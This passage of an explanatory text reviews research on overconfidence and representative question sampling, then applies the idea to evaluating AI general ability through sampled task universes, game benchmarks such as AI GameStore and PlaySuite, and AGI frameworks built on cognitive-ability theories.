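A typical question was "Which city has more inhabitants, Hyderabad or Islamabad?" The participant chose an answer and then stated how confident she was that it was correct, from 50% for a pure guess to 100% for certainty. After many questions, the experimenter calculated

overconfidence = mean confidence − proportion correct

Someone who is 75% confident on average and gets 60% of the answers right is overconfident by 15 percentage points. A negative difference means underconfidence.

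Most experiments found overconfidence, and rewards, warnings and clearer instructions did little to reduce it. Some psychologists thought people choose an answer first and then search their memories for evidence that supports it, while others blamed wishful thinking.

Gigerenzer and colleagues looked instead at how the questions were chosen. People who write general-knowledge tests want to find the limits of what others know, so they prefer difficult or surprising questions. They might ask whether New York or Rome is farther north, because nearly everyone wrongly picks New York. They are unlikely to ask the same about Berlin and Rome. Gigerenzer and colleagues found no study of confidence in general knowledge that had defined a set of possible questions and drawn a random sample from it.

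### A cue that usually works

Gigerenzer and colleagues proposed that people who don't know an answer look for a cue that has been reliable in their experience, and that their confidence matches its reliability. One cue to a West German city's size was whether it had a football team in the Bundesliga, the top division. Among cities of more than 100,000 people, when only one city in a pair had a team, that city was larger 91% of the time. In one exception, Leverkusen had a team but the much larger Essen did not.

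Suppose a woman answers 100 questions about such pairs. She always picks the city with a team and says she is 91% confident in each answer. If this cue gives the right answer to 91 of the questions, she is neither overconfident nor underconfident.

Now suppose a quiz writer picks 20 of the 100 pairs and includes all nine exceptions because they are more interesting. The woman gets only 11 right, or 55%, but has no reason to lower her confidence.

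| Questions | Mean confidence | Correct | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 pairs | 91% | 91% | 0 points |
| 20 pairs, including all nine exceptions | 91% | 55% | 36 points |
| 20 pairs with no exceptions | 91% | 100% | −9 points |

She knows the same things and reasons the same way each time. She could avoid the 36 points only if she knew how the quiz writer chose the pairs.

### Random pairs of German cities

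To test the idea, Gigerenzer and colleagues listed the 65 West German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants and drew 25 at random. They asked 80 students at the University of Konstanz which city was larger in each of the 300 possible pairs. The same students answered 50 general-knowledge questions from an earlier study, such as whether Buddha or Aristotle was born first. A second experiment used 97 new students and a new random draw of 21 cities, which made 210 pairs.

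| Experiment | Questions | Mean confidence | Correct | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | General knowledge | 66.7% | 52.9% | 13.8 points |
| First | Random city pairs | 70.8% | 71.7% | −0.9 points |
| Second | General knowledge | 71.6% | 56.2% | 15.4 points |
| Second | Random city pairs | 78.1% | 75.3% | 2.8 points |

In the first experiment, the researchers also warned half of the students about overconfidence and offered a prize for the best performance to half. Neither of these usual remedies reduced overconfidence, so the choice of questions had a much larger effect.

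The students still misjudged some answers, even though their overconfidence averaged near zero. In the first experiment, they were right on only 90.8% of the city questions they said they were certain about, and they were too cautious about answers they had marked as guesses. In the second experiment, 60 of the 97 students were overconfident on the city questions and 37 were underconfident.

The two sets of questions also differed in subject matter, which might have explained the result. To check, Gigerenzer and colleagues picked 50 of the city questions that were as hard for the students as the 50 general-knowledge questions. Overconfidence returned, so asking about cities had not removed it. But this check can't separate the effects of selection and difficulty, because the researchers picked the city questions by how often students got them wrong.

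After every 50 questions, the students also estimated how many they had answered correctly. On the general-knowledge questions, their estimates were only about one too low on average, even though they had been overconfident about individual answers. On the random city pairs, their estimates were about nine too low. Gigerenzer and colleagues suggest that students base such estimates on their experience of tests, which usually contain tricky questions, so they allowed for tricks that the city questions didn't contain.

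Peter Juslin, a psychologist at Uppsala University, had been developing similar ideas. *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research* (Juslin, Winman and Olsson, 2000), a later review, reports that his 1994 study also found almost no overconfidence on representative questions, of which people answered roughly 70% to 80% correctly. Juslin attributed the usual finding of overconfidence to the informal way experimenters select questions from almanacs.

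### Were the random questions just easier?

Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky replied in 1992 that Gigerenzer's students had got 72% of the city questions right but only 53% of the others. In earlier experiments, people had been more overconfident on hard questions than on easy ones, and often underconfident on very easy ones. Psychologists call this the hard-easy effect. If it was a real feature of human judgement, it could explain the difference in overconfidence between the two sets, regardless of how the experimenters had selected the questions.

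Griffin and Tversky asked people to compare American states. Participants got 68% right on population, 51% on voting rates and 49% on education levels, and were more confident than these scores justified. The last two results are hard to explain by trick questions. People who score no better than chance should say they are about 50% confident, and higher confidence suggests that they trusted cues that didn't work. Griffin and Tversky attributed the overconfidence to people paying too much attention to how strongly the evidence points to an answer and too little to how reliable it is.

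Brenner, Koehler and colleagues also argued that random sampling does not eliminate overconfidence in *Overconfidence in Probability and Frequency Judgments* (1996). In their experiment, one group read a personality profile and predicted how that person would answer two-choice questions. A second group estimated how often people would give each answer. Both groups were overconfident, whereas Gigerenzer's students had been overconfident only about single answers.

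Juslin and colleagues tried to settle the matter by reviewing results from 130 separate groups of participants who had answered two-choice general-knowledge questions. They counted a set of questions as representative only if its designers had defined a population, such as all the countries in the world, and sampled from it at random.

| | Selected questions (95 groups) | Representative questions (35 groups) |
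|---|---|---|
| Mean confidence | 73% | 73% |
| Correct | 64% | 72% |
| Overconfidence | 9 points | 1 point |
| Average bias in either direction | 10 points | 3 points |

People were equally confident on selected and representative questions but got fewer of the selected ones right, as the theory of misleading cues predicts. To control for difficulty, Juslin and colleagues compared only sets on which people scored below 70%, matched so that the average score was 65% for both kinds of question. In these sets, overconfidence was 10 percentage points on the selected questions and 5 on the representative ones.

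This comparison partly supports both sides. Selection still made a difference when difficulty was equal, so the hard-easy effect can't explain the whole difference between selected and representative sets. The comparison may understate the effect of selection, because misleading questions are part of what makes selected sets hard. But people were still overconfident on hard questions that nobody had chosen to mislead them, although the evidence for this comes from only 12 representative sets.

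### How random error can look like overconfidence

Juslin and colleagues argued that much of the remaining overconfidence on hard questions came from the way experimenters measured it. One problem is response error, where the number a person marks differs from how confident she feels. On a scale from 50% to 100%, someone who is guessing can only err upwards, and someone who is certain can only err downwards. Suppose a person guesses on every question but carelessly marks 60% on a fifth of them. Her mean confidence is 52% and she should get about 50% right, so she looks overconfident. A person who knows every answer and makes similar slips looks underconfident. Together they produce a hard-easy effect, although neither misjudges her own knowledge.

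Another problem is that researchers use the proportion correct twice, to measure difficulty and to calculate overconfidence. Suppose two groups are 75% confident and would both get 75% right in the long run. By chance, one group gets 70% on its test and the other gets 80%. The first test looks harder and its group appears overconfident by 5 points, while the second test looks easier and its group appears underconfident by 5 points. Researchers can avoid this by using half of the questions to measure difficulty and the other half to measure overconfidence.

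Juslin and colleagues corrected for both problems in 17 representative sets from their own laboratory. Before the corrections, people were about 6 points more overconfident on a set for every 10 points lower they scored on it. The corrections reduced this to 2 points. With so few sets, the true figure could plausibly be anything from slightly below zero to nearly 5 points, and the researchers warned that errors in the two corrections might add up. The results suggest that the hard-easy effect is small, but they don't rule out a moderate one.

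*The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence* (Merkle, 2009) works out mathematically when the effect should appear and concludes that almost any kind of judge will show it. If this is right, the effect is poor evidence for a flaw in human reasoning, because people without the flaw would show it too.

The two sides also disagreed about how a real bias would appear. Juslin and colleagues expected it to cause overconfidence at most levels of difficulty, and they found no study in which people scored above 75% on representative questions and were significantly overconfident. But a real bias could affect only hard questions. Someone who trusts weak evidence too much will often be overconfident when only weak evidence is available, but may not be when the evidence is good.

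### Which questions the random samples represent

The Konstanz experiments show that the same people can appear clearly overconfident or well calibrated depending on how a researcher selects the questions. Overconfidence on a quiz therefore can't be used to estimate overconfidence across all general knowledge. A random sample of questions can support an estimate, subject to sampling error, but only for the set the researcher drew it from.

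The researchers still had to choose which topic to draw questions from. Gigerenzer and colleagues chose German cities partly because their students would be familiar with them. Griffin and Tversky chose facts about American states, including some about which people knew almost nothing. Because the topics weren't chosen at random, a researcher could draw random pairs within each and still reach opposite conclusions. Using several topics is better, and Gigerenzer and colleagues cite a 1991 study by Juslin that did so and found overconfidence close to zero overall. But there is no agreed list of everything people might have to judge.

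Random pairs may also differ from the comparisons people make in daily life, since few people need to know whether Solingen is larger than Heidelberg. Brunswik avoided this problem by sampling moments from one woman's day, but his study provided little evidence about how other people judge.

Researchers also continued to disagree about the cause of overconfidence. Harvey (1997) concluded that no single theory could explain all the factors that affect confidence. Moore and Healy (2008) objected that researchers often assume that different kinds of overconfidence have the same cause. One kind is being too sure of an estimate, even a modest one. For example, people might each be at least 90% sure that they scored below 5 on a ten-question quiz when 20% of them scored above 5.

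Juslin and colleagues limited their conclusion to two-choice questions. They note that people are considerably more overconfident when they have to give a range they think contains the right number, such as a city's population. They attribute most of the difference to random error affecting the two formats differently, but they also found a modest bias specific to ranges. So even with a perfect sample of cities, changing the form of the question could change how overconfident people appear.

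## Drawing a broad sample of tasks

Gigerenzer and his colleagues could draw questions at random because they had a complete list of large West German cities. An evaluator who wants to apply Brunswik's representative design to AI has no complete list of cognitive tasks, so she has to decide which tasks belong on one. The procedure has five steps.

1. State the task universe precisely enough that two people would agree on whether a given task belongs to it. "The tasks in this hospital's job descriptions" passes this test, but "anything that requires intelligence" doesn't.
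2. List the tasks, or write a procedure that generates them. Someone who lists addition, subtraction, multiplication and division separately gives arithmetic four chances of selection, while someone who lists "arithmetic" gives it one.
3. Choose the weights. An evaluator who counts every task equally has also made a choice, because her weights then depend on how finely she divided the list.
4. Draw tasks at random, giving each a chance of selection in proportion to its weight. If some kinds of task are rare but important, she can draw a set number from each kind and restore the weights when she calculates the average.
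5. Fix the sample and the scoring rules before running any system. This includes a rule for faulty tasks. If she looks for faults only in the tasks a system failed, she will remove undeserved failures, keep undeserved successes and push the score up.

The first step is the hardest when the conclusion is about general ability, and researchers have proposed very different universes.

### All computable environments

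Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined one of the widest universes in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). It contains every environment that a computer program could simulate, where an environment is anything that responds to an agent's actions with observations and rewards. Their measure is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ, π), summed over every environment μ

Here π is the agent, and V(μ, π) is its expected total reward in environment μ. The definition includes only environments where the total reward has a limit. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it.

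The formula has the same form as average performance, with environments in place of tasks, reward in place of the score, and 2^(−K(μ)) as the weight. *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007) explains that the weights can't all be equal because there are infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simple environments, and each extra bit in an environment's shortest program halves its weight. A 10-bit program gives a weight of 1/1,024, and a 20-bit program gives about one in a million. The weights favour agents that follow Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the observations.

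Nobody can calculate this score, because no program can find the Kolmogorov complexity of every environment. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) therefore describes the measure as a theoretical definition that researchers cannot use directly to test real agents. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber, 2011) suggests replacing the weights with ones that favour environments a computer can run quickly.

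The weights also depend on the reference machine, which is in effect the programming language used to measure program length. Changing the language changes K by at most a fixed number of bits. This matters little for long programs, but short programs carry most of the weight. If a new language shortens one environment's program by ten bits and leaves another's unchanged, the first environment's weight relative to the second is multiplied by 1,024.

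*Universal Intelligence* is meant to apply to machines of any kind, and its universe of tasks is a poor match for claims about human-like ability. *AI GameStore* objects that most of the weight in such a universe would go to games that people would never build or enjoy playing.

### What people learn, do for pay and play

"Everything people can learn" is much closer to what most people mean by human-level ability. It includes speaking Finnish, juggling, identifying birds and comforting a friend. But nobody has a list of these tasks, and there is no natural way to count them. Languages, for example, could count as one task or several thousand. Psychologists' taxonomies of cognitive abilities help organize the tasks, but they only classify abilities, so the evaluator still has to find tasks that test them.

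Paid work is easier to list, since governments publish descriptions of occupations and the tasks they involve. An evaluator can weight these tasks by the hours people spend on them or by the wages employers pay. Weighting by wages counts an hour of surgery far more than an hour of cleaning. Either way, the list leaves out unpaid work, such as raising one's own children.

Paid work also changes with technology. Companies once employed rooms full of people to do arithmetic, but machines took over that work, so a list of present-day jobs contains very little of it. Employers have already removed many of the tasks that machines do best, which means that even a random sample of paid work is partly selected by machine performance.

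*AI GameStore* proposes sampling tasks from all the games that people have designed, or could design, for other people to play. It weights each game by how likely people are to create it and pass it on. It argues that people make games as small versions of real activities, so games together exercise planning, movement, negotiation and most other human skills. Games also have clear rules that new players can learn.

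Sampling only from games leaves out some common tasks, because people choose games for enjoyment. Checking an invoice line by line would make a bad game, but many people do it every week. A system's results on a sample of games support a conclusion about how well it checks invoices only if the same abilities matter in both, and the evaluator would need results from outside games to find that out.

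### How weights reverse a ranking

Suppose system A scores 90% on language tasks and 40% on spatial tasks, while system B scores 70% on both.

| Weight on language tasks | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 65% | 70% |
| 60% | 70% | 70% |
| 80% | 80% | 70% |

In a universe of office work, language tasks might get 80% of the weight, which would put system A ahead, while equal weights put system B ahead. Both rankings are correct for their own universe, so we can't say which system is more general until someone chooses the weights.

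Real scores can behave the same way. In *PlaySuite*, Varghese, Vettoruzzo and colleagues (2026) tested 14 open models, which anyone can download, on 5,734 video games by independent developers. Of the games, 5,630 came from itch.io, a website where developers publish their work, and 104 came from PyWeek, a game-programming contest. An AI judge watched a video of each attempt and rated progress from 0 (none) to 4 (finished the game).

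When the models had no record of their earlier moves, GUI-Owl averaged 0.56 on the itch.io games and 0.79 on the PyWeek games, while InternVL2.5 averaged 0.54 and 0.91. If every game counts equally, GUI-Owl is slightly ahead, because itch.io supplied 98% of the games. If each website counts equally, InternVL2.5 leads by 0.725 to 0.675.

The choice of weights doesn't always affect a ranking this much. When Varghese and colleagues ranked the models separately on each genre of itch.io game, the correlations with the overall ranking ranged from 0.88 to 0.99. But the scores themselves still depended on the mix of genres. Models did best on simulation games (0.89) and worst on adventure games (0.54), which were by far the most common. Across the eight genres with at least 60 games, average progress is about 0.63 if every game counts equally and about 0.72 if every genre does.

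An evaluator might draw a set number of games from each genre so that rare genres are included. Only 72 of the 5,630 itch.io games in the same collection are racing games, so a random draw of 50 would contain fewer than one racing game on average.

### Why many tasks matter more than many items

Once an evaluator has a universe of tasks and weights, she has to decide how many tasks to sample and how many items to use for each. With 2,000 items, she could test 10 tasks with 200 items each or 200 tasks with 10 items each.

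Generalizability theory gives the answer. It splits the variation in scores into parts that come from different sources, such as tasks, items and graders, and calculates how far more of each would reduce the error. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), which applies it to AI benchmarks, credits the theory to the psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues (1972) and to Robert Brennan (2001). For a random draw from a large universe,

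variance of the mean = (task variance ÷ number of tasks) + (item variance ÷ total number of items)

Task variance measures how much the system's underlying score differs between tasks, and item variance measures how much its results differ between items of the same task. If task variance is 0.09, scores on different tasks typically lie about 30 percentage points from the average. If item variance is 0.07, the total variance is 0.16, which is consistent with a system that gets 80% of right-or-wrong items correct (0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16).

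| Design | Part from tasks | Part from items | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tasks, 200 items each | 0.009 | 0.000035 | 9.5 points |
| 200 tasks, 10 items each | 0.00045 | 0.000035 | 2.2 points |

If the system averages 80% on the sample, the 95% range for its average over the universe is about 61% to 99% with the first design and 76% to 84% with the second. Adding items to the ten tasks barely narrows the first range. Even with a million items per task, the standard error would be 9.5 points, because another maze slightly improves the estimate of how well the system solves mazes but gives no information about how well it summarises stories. The evaluator will still be tempted to add items, since a new item usually costs less to make than a new task.

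The formula applies to a very large universe of tasks. If the universe contains only fifty tasks and she tests all of them, her choice of tasks causes no error.

These figures also show why she should fix her sample in advance. If she drew five samples of ten tasks each and reported only the highest mean score, she would overstate the system's performance by about 11 points on average.

The same reasoning applies to anything else the evaluator samples. *Ask Which, Not How Good* covers benchmarks where a language model grades the answers. If each grader favours certain systems, only adding graders helps correct this, however many items the benchmark has. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) adds that enlarging an evaluation doesn't average out the effects of choices it keeps fixed, such as the scoring method. It recommends trying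 other choices and reporting how much the result changes.

Comparing systems is easier than estimating one system's average score, because a hard task tends to lower every system's score. To measure how many games a comparison needs, Varghese and colleagues drew random samples from their itch.io collection and compared each sample's ranking of the 14 models with the ranking from all 5,630 games.

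| Games in the sample | Median correlation with the full ranking | Samples with the same top model |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.846 | 49.0% |
| 200 | 0.937 | 55.5% |
| 500 | 0.969 | 70.0% |
| 2,000 | 0.987 | 87.5% |

Fifty games are enough to separate the strong models from the weak ones, but not to identify the best, because the top two had close averages of 0.84 and 0.82. The figures make large samples look slightly better than they are, since a sample of 2,000 includes more than a third of the games it is compared with.

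### AI GameStore

*AI GameStore* (February 2026) took a small sample of human games. Its researchers started with the Apple App Store's top 100 games in each of five categories (action, adventure, casual, puzzle and board) in 15 countries. These charts have 7,500 places in total but probably contain fewer different games, since the same game can appear in many countries. The researchers also added the top 500 independent games from Steam, a store for computer games.

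They kept games with at least 10,000 reviews and an average rating above 4.5 out of 5. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash then rated how suitable each game was for the test. Suitable games could be played within a few minutes, written in JavaScript and scored easily, and did not depend on specialised knowledge the way poker does. This left 100 games.

The researchers could not use the original games because of copyright and incompatible software, so they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write a new version of each game from its description. Every version used only keyboard controls, could be paused, kept a score and had several levels. A language model tested the code and fixed errors. One of the researchers then played each game and asked for changes until it worked and resembled the original, which took 4.7 rounds on average. The whole process took about half an hour per game.

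The researchers recruited 106 people online, and each played ten randomly assigned games for two minutes each, so each game had about eleven players. Seven models played every game three times: Claude Opus 4.5, Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen3-VL-32B, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5 mini. The models were too slow to play in real time, so the software paused the game after each second of play. During each pause, the model received recent screenshots, its previous actions and its own notes, and chose its key presses for the next second. A full session had 120 of these turns.

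*AI GameStore* reports that the best models scored less than 10% of the human average on most games. All seven models scored less than 1% of the human median on 30–40% of the games. On most of the others they reached 10–30%, and on a few easy games they beat the median player. They also took 12 to 18 times as long as people to finish a session.

The researchers set the median human score on each game to 100 and combined the scores across games with a geometric mean. GPT-5.2 did best, at about 8, and Qwen3-VL-32B came last, at about 5. The differences between the top six models could be due to chance.

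As with GPT-5's domain scores, very low results pull a geometric mean down sharply. If a model scores 0 on 35 games and 25 on the other 65, its ordinary average is just over 16. Its geometric mean is about 8 if each zero is replaced with 1, as *AI GameStore* does, and below 4 if each zero is replaced with 0.1. The size of the gap between models and people therefore depends on the method of averaging, but a typical player was well ahead on most of the games by any method. A score of 8 also doesn't mean that a model has 8% of a person's ability, because points in a game need not rise in proportion to skill.

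Using more games made the estimates more precise. GPT-5.2's 95% interval ran from 5.9 to 11.3 on all 100 games and from 2.7 to 16.2 on the ten that the researchers made public. Gemini 2.5 Pro also replaced GPT-5.2 in first place on those ten.

This result matters because the researchers did not choose these particular games for being hard for AI. Unlike the format of ARC-AGI-3, the App Store charts reflect what customers like, and the researchers did not remove any game because a model could play it. The large gap between people and AI systems at unfamiliar games in early 2026 was therefore not just a product of adversarial selection. The researchers may still have chosen games as their universe because they expected models to struggle there, and a neutral draw from that universe can't correct for that choice.

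### How representative the hundred games are

The charts measure phone downloads, so they leave out games such as charades, football and hide-and-seek. *AI GameStore* acknowledges that it covers only casual digital games so far. Popularity also mainly determined which games were included. All included games then counted equally, whereas games that spread further would have more weight in the stated universe.

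The suitability filter removed whole kinds of game, and it isn't clear whether this helped or hurt the language models. Their training data includes a lot of writing about poker, so leaving it out may have lowered their scores. Leaving out long games may have raised their scores, because those games require more memory and planning, which were among the models' weakest areas. The researchers could roughly estimate the net effect by testing a few of the rejected games.

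The sample covered some abilities very little. Three of the researchers rated each game from 0 to 5 on how much it required each of seven abilities. The average was 2.23 for visual processing but only 0.20 for memory. With whole-number ratings, an average of 0.20 means that at most 20 of the 100 games required any memory. The finding that models did especially badly on memory games therefore comes from a small part of the sample.

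The ten public games also demand more planning and memory than the full set, although the researchers call them representative. Their average demand for planning is 2.20, against 0.95 for all 100 games, and for memory it is 0.60 against 0.20. A developer who practised on them would get a misleading idea of the private games.

The new versions seem to resemble the originals. Participants who compared video clips rated the games' mechanics as 85.6% similar to those of the source game and 16.8% similar to those of other games. For mental demands, the ratings were 80.6% and 29.9%. But people can't tell from a short clip whether the later levels are as well designed, and the researchers admit that language models often produce levels that are trivial or impossible.

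The interface let people react to a falling object at once, but models had to commit to a full second of key presses. The game paused, with no time limit, while a model chose its key presses. The best models scored about the same on games that needed little timing as on other games, so slow reactions can't be the main reason for their low scores.

Other features of the interface may still matter, and *AI GameStore* tried only one. In *PlaySuite*, adding a record of the last three moves to the interface raised one model's average progress on the itch.io games from 0.71 to 1.02, lowered another's from 0.67 to 0.27, and changed which model came first. A single interface will suit some models better than others, even if the evaluator has sampled the games well.

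Finally, *AI GameStore* aims to compare how people and machines learn to play, but many games take hours to learn, and two minutes is only enough time to test how well a player starts. On the ten public games, people's scores rose steadily, while the models often scored a few points and then stalled. A longer session would have widened the gap if the models had stayed stuck, but narrowed it if they needed more time to work out the rules.

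### Later results

*PlaySuite*, published later in 2026, used a much larger sample of games than *AI GameStore* and a looser popularity rule, which required only five ratings and an average above 3 out of 5. Without a record of earlier moves, the best model at least gained points or reached a new area in 19.5% of its runs on the itch.io games and 37.0% on the PyWeek games. This supports *AI GameStore*'s finding that models make little progress on most games. But all the models in *PlaySuite* were open, most were small, and few were newer than the seven in *AI GameStore*, which date from 2025. The results are therefore weak evidence about the strongest commercial systems.

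Those systems score higher on PlayerBench, a benchmark introduced in *Game2Player* (2026) that admits any game the researchers can download. The strongest commercial models make about 60% progress on it. This can't be compared directly with the 8% in *AI GameStore*, because one figure measures progress through set tasks and the other measures points relative to a median player. Results also differ between PlayerBench and *GameWorld* (2026), a set of 34 games. *Game2Player* suggests this is likely because GameWorld uses only games whose source code is available. Even a technical rule like this can change how hard the sample is.

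*DiG-bench* (2026) consists of 70 games in which the main difficulty is discovering the rules, and at least one person beat each game on the first attempt. Claude Opus 5 beat 50 of them, and the weakest model beat one. It is therefore now too strong to say that a language model facing a game it hasn't seen will meet "almost certain failure", as Julian Togelius of New York University and his colleagues did in a statement quoted in Popular Science's *Humans can still beat AI at video games*.

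DiG-bench covers a narrower range of tasks than the app charts, so it can't show how far the gap reported in *AI GameStore* has closed. The best way to find out would be to run current models, with the same interface, on the same 100 games, 90 of which the researchers have kept private. The researchers didn't use older models' failures to choose the games, so a rise in scores would not include the false progress that a new system can show on tasks chosen because an older one failed them.

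## Tests built from cognitive science

AI GameStore took its tasks from the games that people download. Another source is the tests of memory, attention, reasoning and other abilities that psychologists and cognitive scientists have devised over more than a century. Some evaluators give these tests to AI systems to find out how well the systems perform, and others to find out whether they respond as people do.

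The same answer can score well on one of these measures and poorly on the other. The two lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion are the same length, but most people see one as longer. A system that calls them equal therefore gets full marks for performance and a low mark for resemblance.

### Google DeepMind's ten faculties

Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (March 2026) focuses on performance and divides cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions (planning, inhibition and flexibility). The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones.

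The framework defines each faculty by what a system can do, regardless of how it does so. Memory, for example, covers how much information a system retains, for how long and how accurately, whether or not the system has anything like human short-term memory. Evaluation has three stages.

1. Evaluators test the system on many tasks for each faculty, including some that isolate a single ability. The tasks vary in format and difficulty. They stay private, so that developers can't train on them, and an independent party checks them.
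2. Evaluators give the same tasks to people, with the same instructions, response format and tools. The people are a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education.
3. For each faculty, evaluators calculate the percentage of people whom the system outperforms.

If a system beats 620 of 1,000 adults on attention and 80 of them on learning, its profile shows the 62nd percentile for attention and the 8th for learning. The framework doesn't combine the ten results into one number.

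So far DeepMind has published profiles only for hypothetical systems. Its researchers found good existing tests of problem solving and perception, but large gaps in tests of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. To fill these gaps, Google ran a competition on its data-science site Kaggle in March and April 2026, with a track for each of the four abilities and a fifth for executive functions. In the launch post for *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Google offered $200,000 in prizes and promised results on 1 June.

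*Kaggle AGI Progress 2026* (2026) describes one entry, a planning test in which a model draws up staff rotas with 105 to 3,360 slots to fill. Optimisation software finds the best possible rota, and the model's rota is scored from 0 to 100 against it. The average score over all models fell from 81.5 on small rotas to 28.6 on large ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro came first with 84.2 overall, compared with 63.1 for Claude Opus 4.6, but the gap was smaller on large rotas, where they scored 53.8 and 47.6. To include such results in a DeepMind profile, an evaluator would also need other tests of executive function and scores from a representative group of adults, many of whom would struggle to fill 3,360 slots without software.

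Software tools also complicate the framework, because they can change which ability a test measures. If a system can search the internet, a history question tests its searching more than its memory. DeepMind's researchers still prefer to test the whole system with its built-in tools, because developers often don't disclose how the parts fit together. They want evaluators to consider the effect of tools on each test and to give human test-takers the same ones.

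### Ten abilities from the theory of intelligence tests

*A Definition of AGI* takes its list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, which most major intelligence tests now follow. Psychologists developed the theory through factor analysis, in which they gave many different tests to many people and looked for groups of tests on which the same people did well. If people with large vocabularies also tend to know a lot of history, but are no quicker than others at comparing shapes, then vocabulary and history probably draw on one ability and comparing shapes on another.

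The theory puts general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as visual processing in the middle, and more than 80 narrow abilities at the bottom. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) reproduces psychologist Kevin McGrew's list of 16 broad abilities. It notes that Hendrycks and colleagues, including McGrew, left out six physical or sensory abilities, such as smell and touch.

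Each of the ten abilities is worth 10 points, divided among narrower tasks. On-the-spot reasoning, for example, has 4 points for induction, 2 for deduction, 2 for theory of mind (working out what others know or believe), 1 for planning and 1 for adapting to unstated rules. In one theory-of-mind item, a shopper picks up a can of mouldy crisps, and the system has to judge whether she is likely to know about the mould.

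| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total out of 100 | 27 | 57 |

(The 58% in Fourati's recalculation is one point higher than the total in this table.)

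At least 28 of the 100 points depend on images or sound. These are the 20 points for visual and auditory processing and 8 of the 10 points for working memory. GPT-4 scored 0 on these 28 points and GPT-5 scored 12, so they account for 12 points of GPT-5's 30-point overall lead.

The total also depends on how finely the list divides each ability. McGrew's list has one ability for storing and retrieving long-term memories, while *A Definition of AGI* has two, which gives long-term memory a fifth of the marks. If we merge them and average the resulting nine abilities equally, GPT-5's total rises from 57% to 61%. DeepMind's researchers don't count speed as a faculty because it partly reflects hardware. If we drop speed instead of merging the memory abilities, the total is 60%.

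These changes are small, but *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out how many such decisions evaluators have to make. CHC theory supplies the list of abilities, but evaluators still have to adapt the human tests, choose the weights, decide what memory aids to allow and choose how to combine the scores. Hendrycks and colleagues say they used equal weights to prioritize breadth. They also specify kinds of task but leave the exact questions open, so that assessors can use the best tests available at the time. This makes it harder for developers to train on the questions, but two careful assessors could give the same system different totals.

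DeepMind's researchers also object that earlier proposals, including this one, lack robust comparisons with people. The definition refers to a "well-educated adult", and testing such adults would show how many of them score 100%.

### An average or a pass mark

*A Definition of AGI* defines AGI as a score of 100%, which requires full marks on every ability. Averaging the scores and setting a pass mark for each ability give the same result at that level, but they can disagree below it. GPT-5's average of 57% suggests that it was more than halfway to AGI. It would have passed five of the ten abilities with a pass mark of 50%, and only two, mathematics and reading/writing, with a pass mark of 100%.

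The choice of average also affects how much an improvement counts. Fourati imagines a successor to GPT-5 that is identical except that it scores 30% on storing memories. Its arithmetic mean is 3 points higher than GPT-5's, but its geometric mean, calculated from the published scores, is about 54%, more than three times GPT-5's.

Fourati supports his stricter index by noting that GPT-5's score of 24% on it is closer to the model's ARC-AGI-2 results than its average score is. Two versions of GPT-5 scored about 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2. This is weak support because ARC-AGI-2's designers were looking for puzzles that AI systems found hard, so we can't use a low score there to judge what a measure of general ability should show.

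According to DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a system that scores below the human median on even one of ten cognitive faculties has "significant cognitive weaknesses". By that standard, most people would have them too. People who do well on one ability tend to do well on others. If every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5 and the scores followed normal distributions, about one person in eleven would be above the median on all ten. If the scores were unrelated, only one in 1,024 would be.

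A system that beats the median on every faculty has outperformed half of the sample on each one, but not the same half each time, and its overall profile is better than most individuals' profiles. Evaluators could make the comparison fairer by also reporting how many people in the sample beat the median on every faculty.

### Three clinical tests

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) evaluates ten models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, on adapted versions of three psychological tests. Psychologists use the original tests to study particular abilities, including in patients with conditions such as schizophrenia.

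- In Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test of abstract reasoning, the test-taker sees a three-by-three grid of patterns and works out the missing one.
- In the spatial working memory test, the test-taker opens boxes to find hidden tokens. A token that turns up in one box reappears in another, and the test-taker should avoid boxes that can't contain one. The score is the share of tokens found, multiplied by one minus the ratio of errors to valid guesses. Someone who finds every token but makes 5 errors in 50 guesses scores 0.90.
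- In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, the test-taker matches cards by colour, shape or number and learns only whether each match was right. After five correct matches in a row, the rule changes without warning.

The best models did as well as people or better on the text versions of all three tests. Most did worse with images, and harder versions lowered their scores further. On the spatial test, GPT-5 scored 0.631 with pictures alone and 0.989 with pictures and text, although the text added no new information. People's scores on this test did not differ significantly between text and pictures.

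Haznitrama and colleagues conclude that people struggle to remember where they have looked, whereas models struggle to use information they already have. But GPT-5's main problem was probably reading the picture, because a written copy should not have helped so much if the model could not use the information. The researchers separate errors of this kind from failures of the ability under test, and find that the weaker models make more of these errors.

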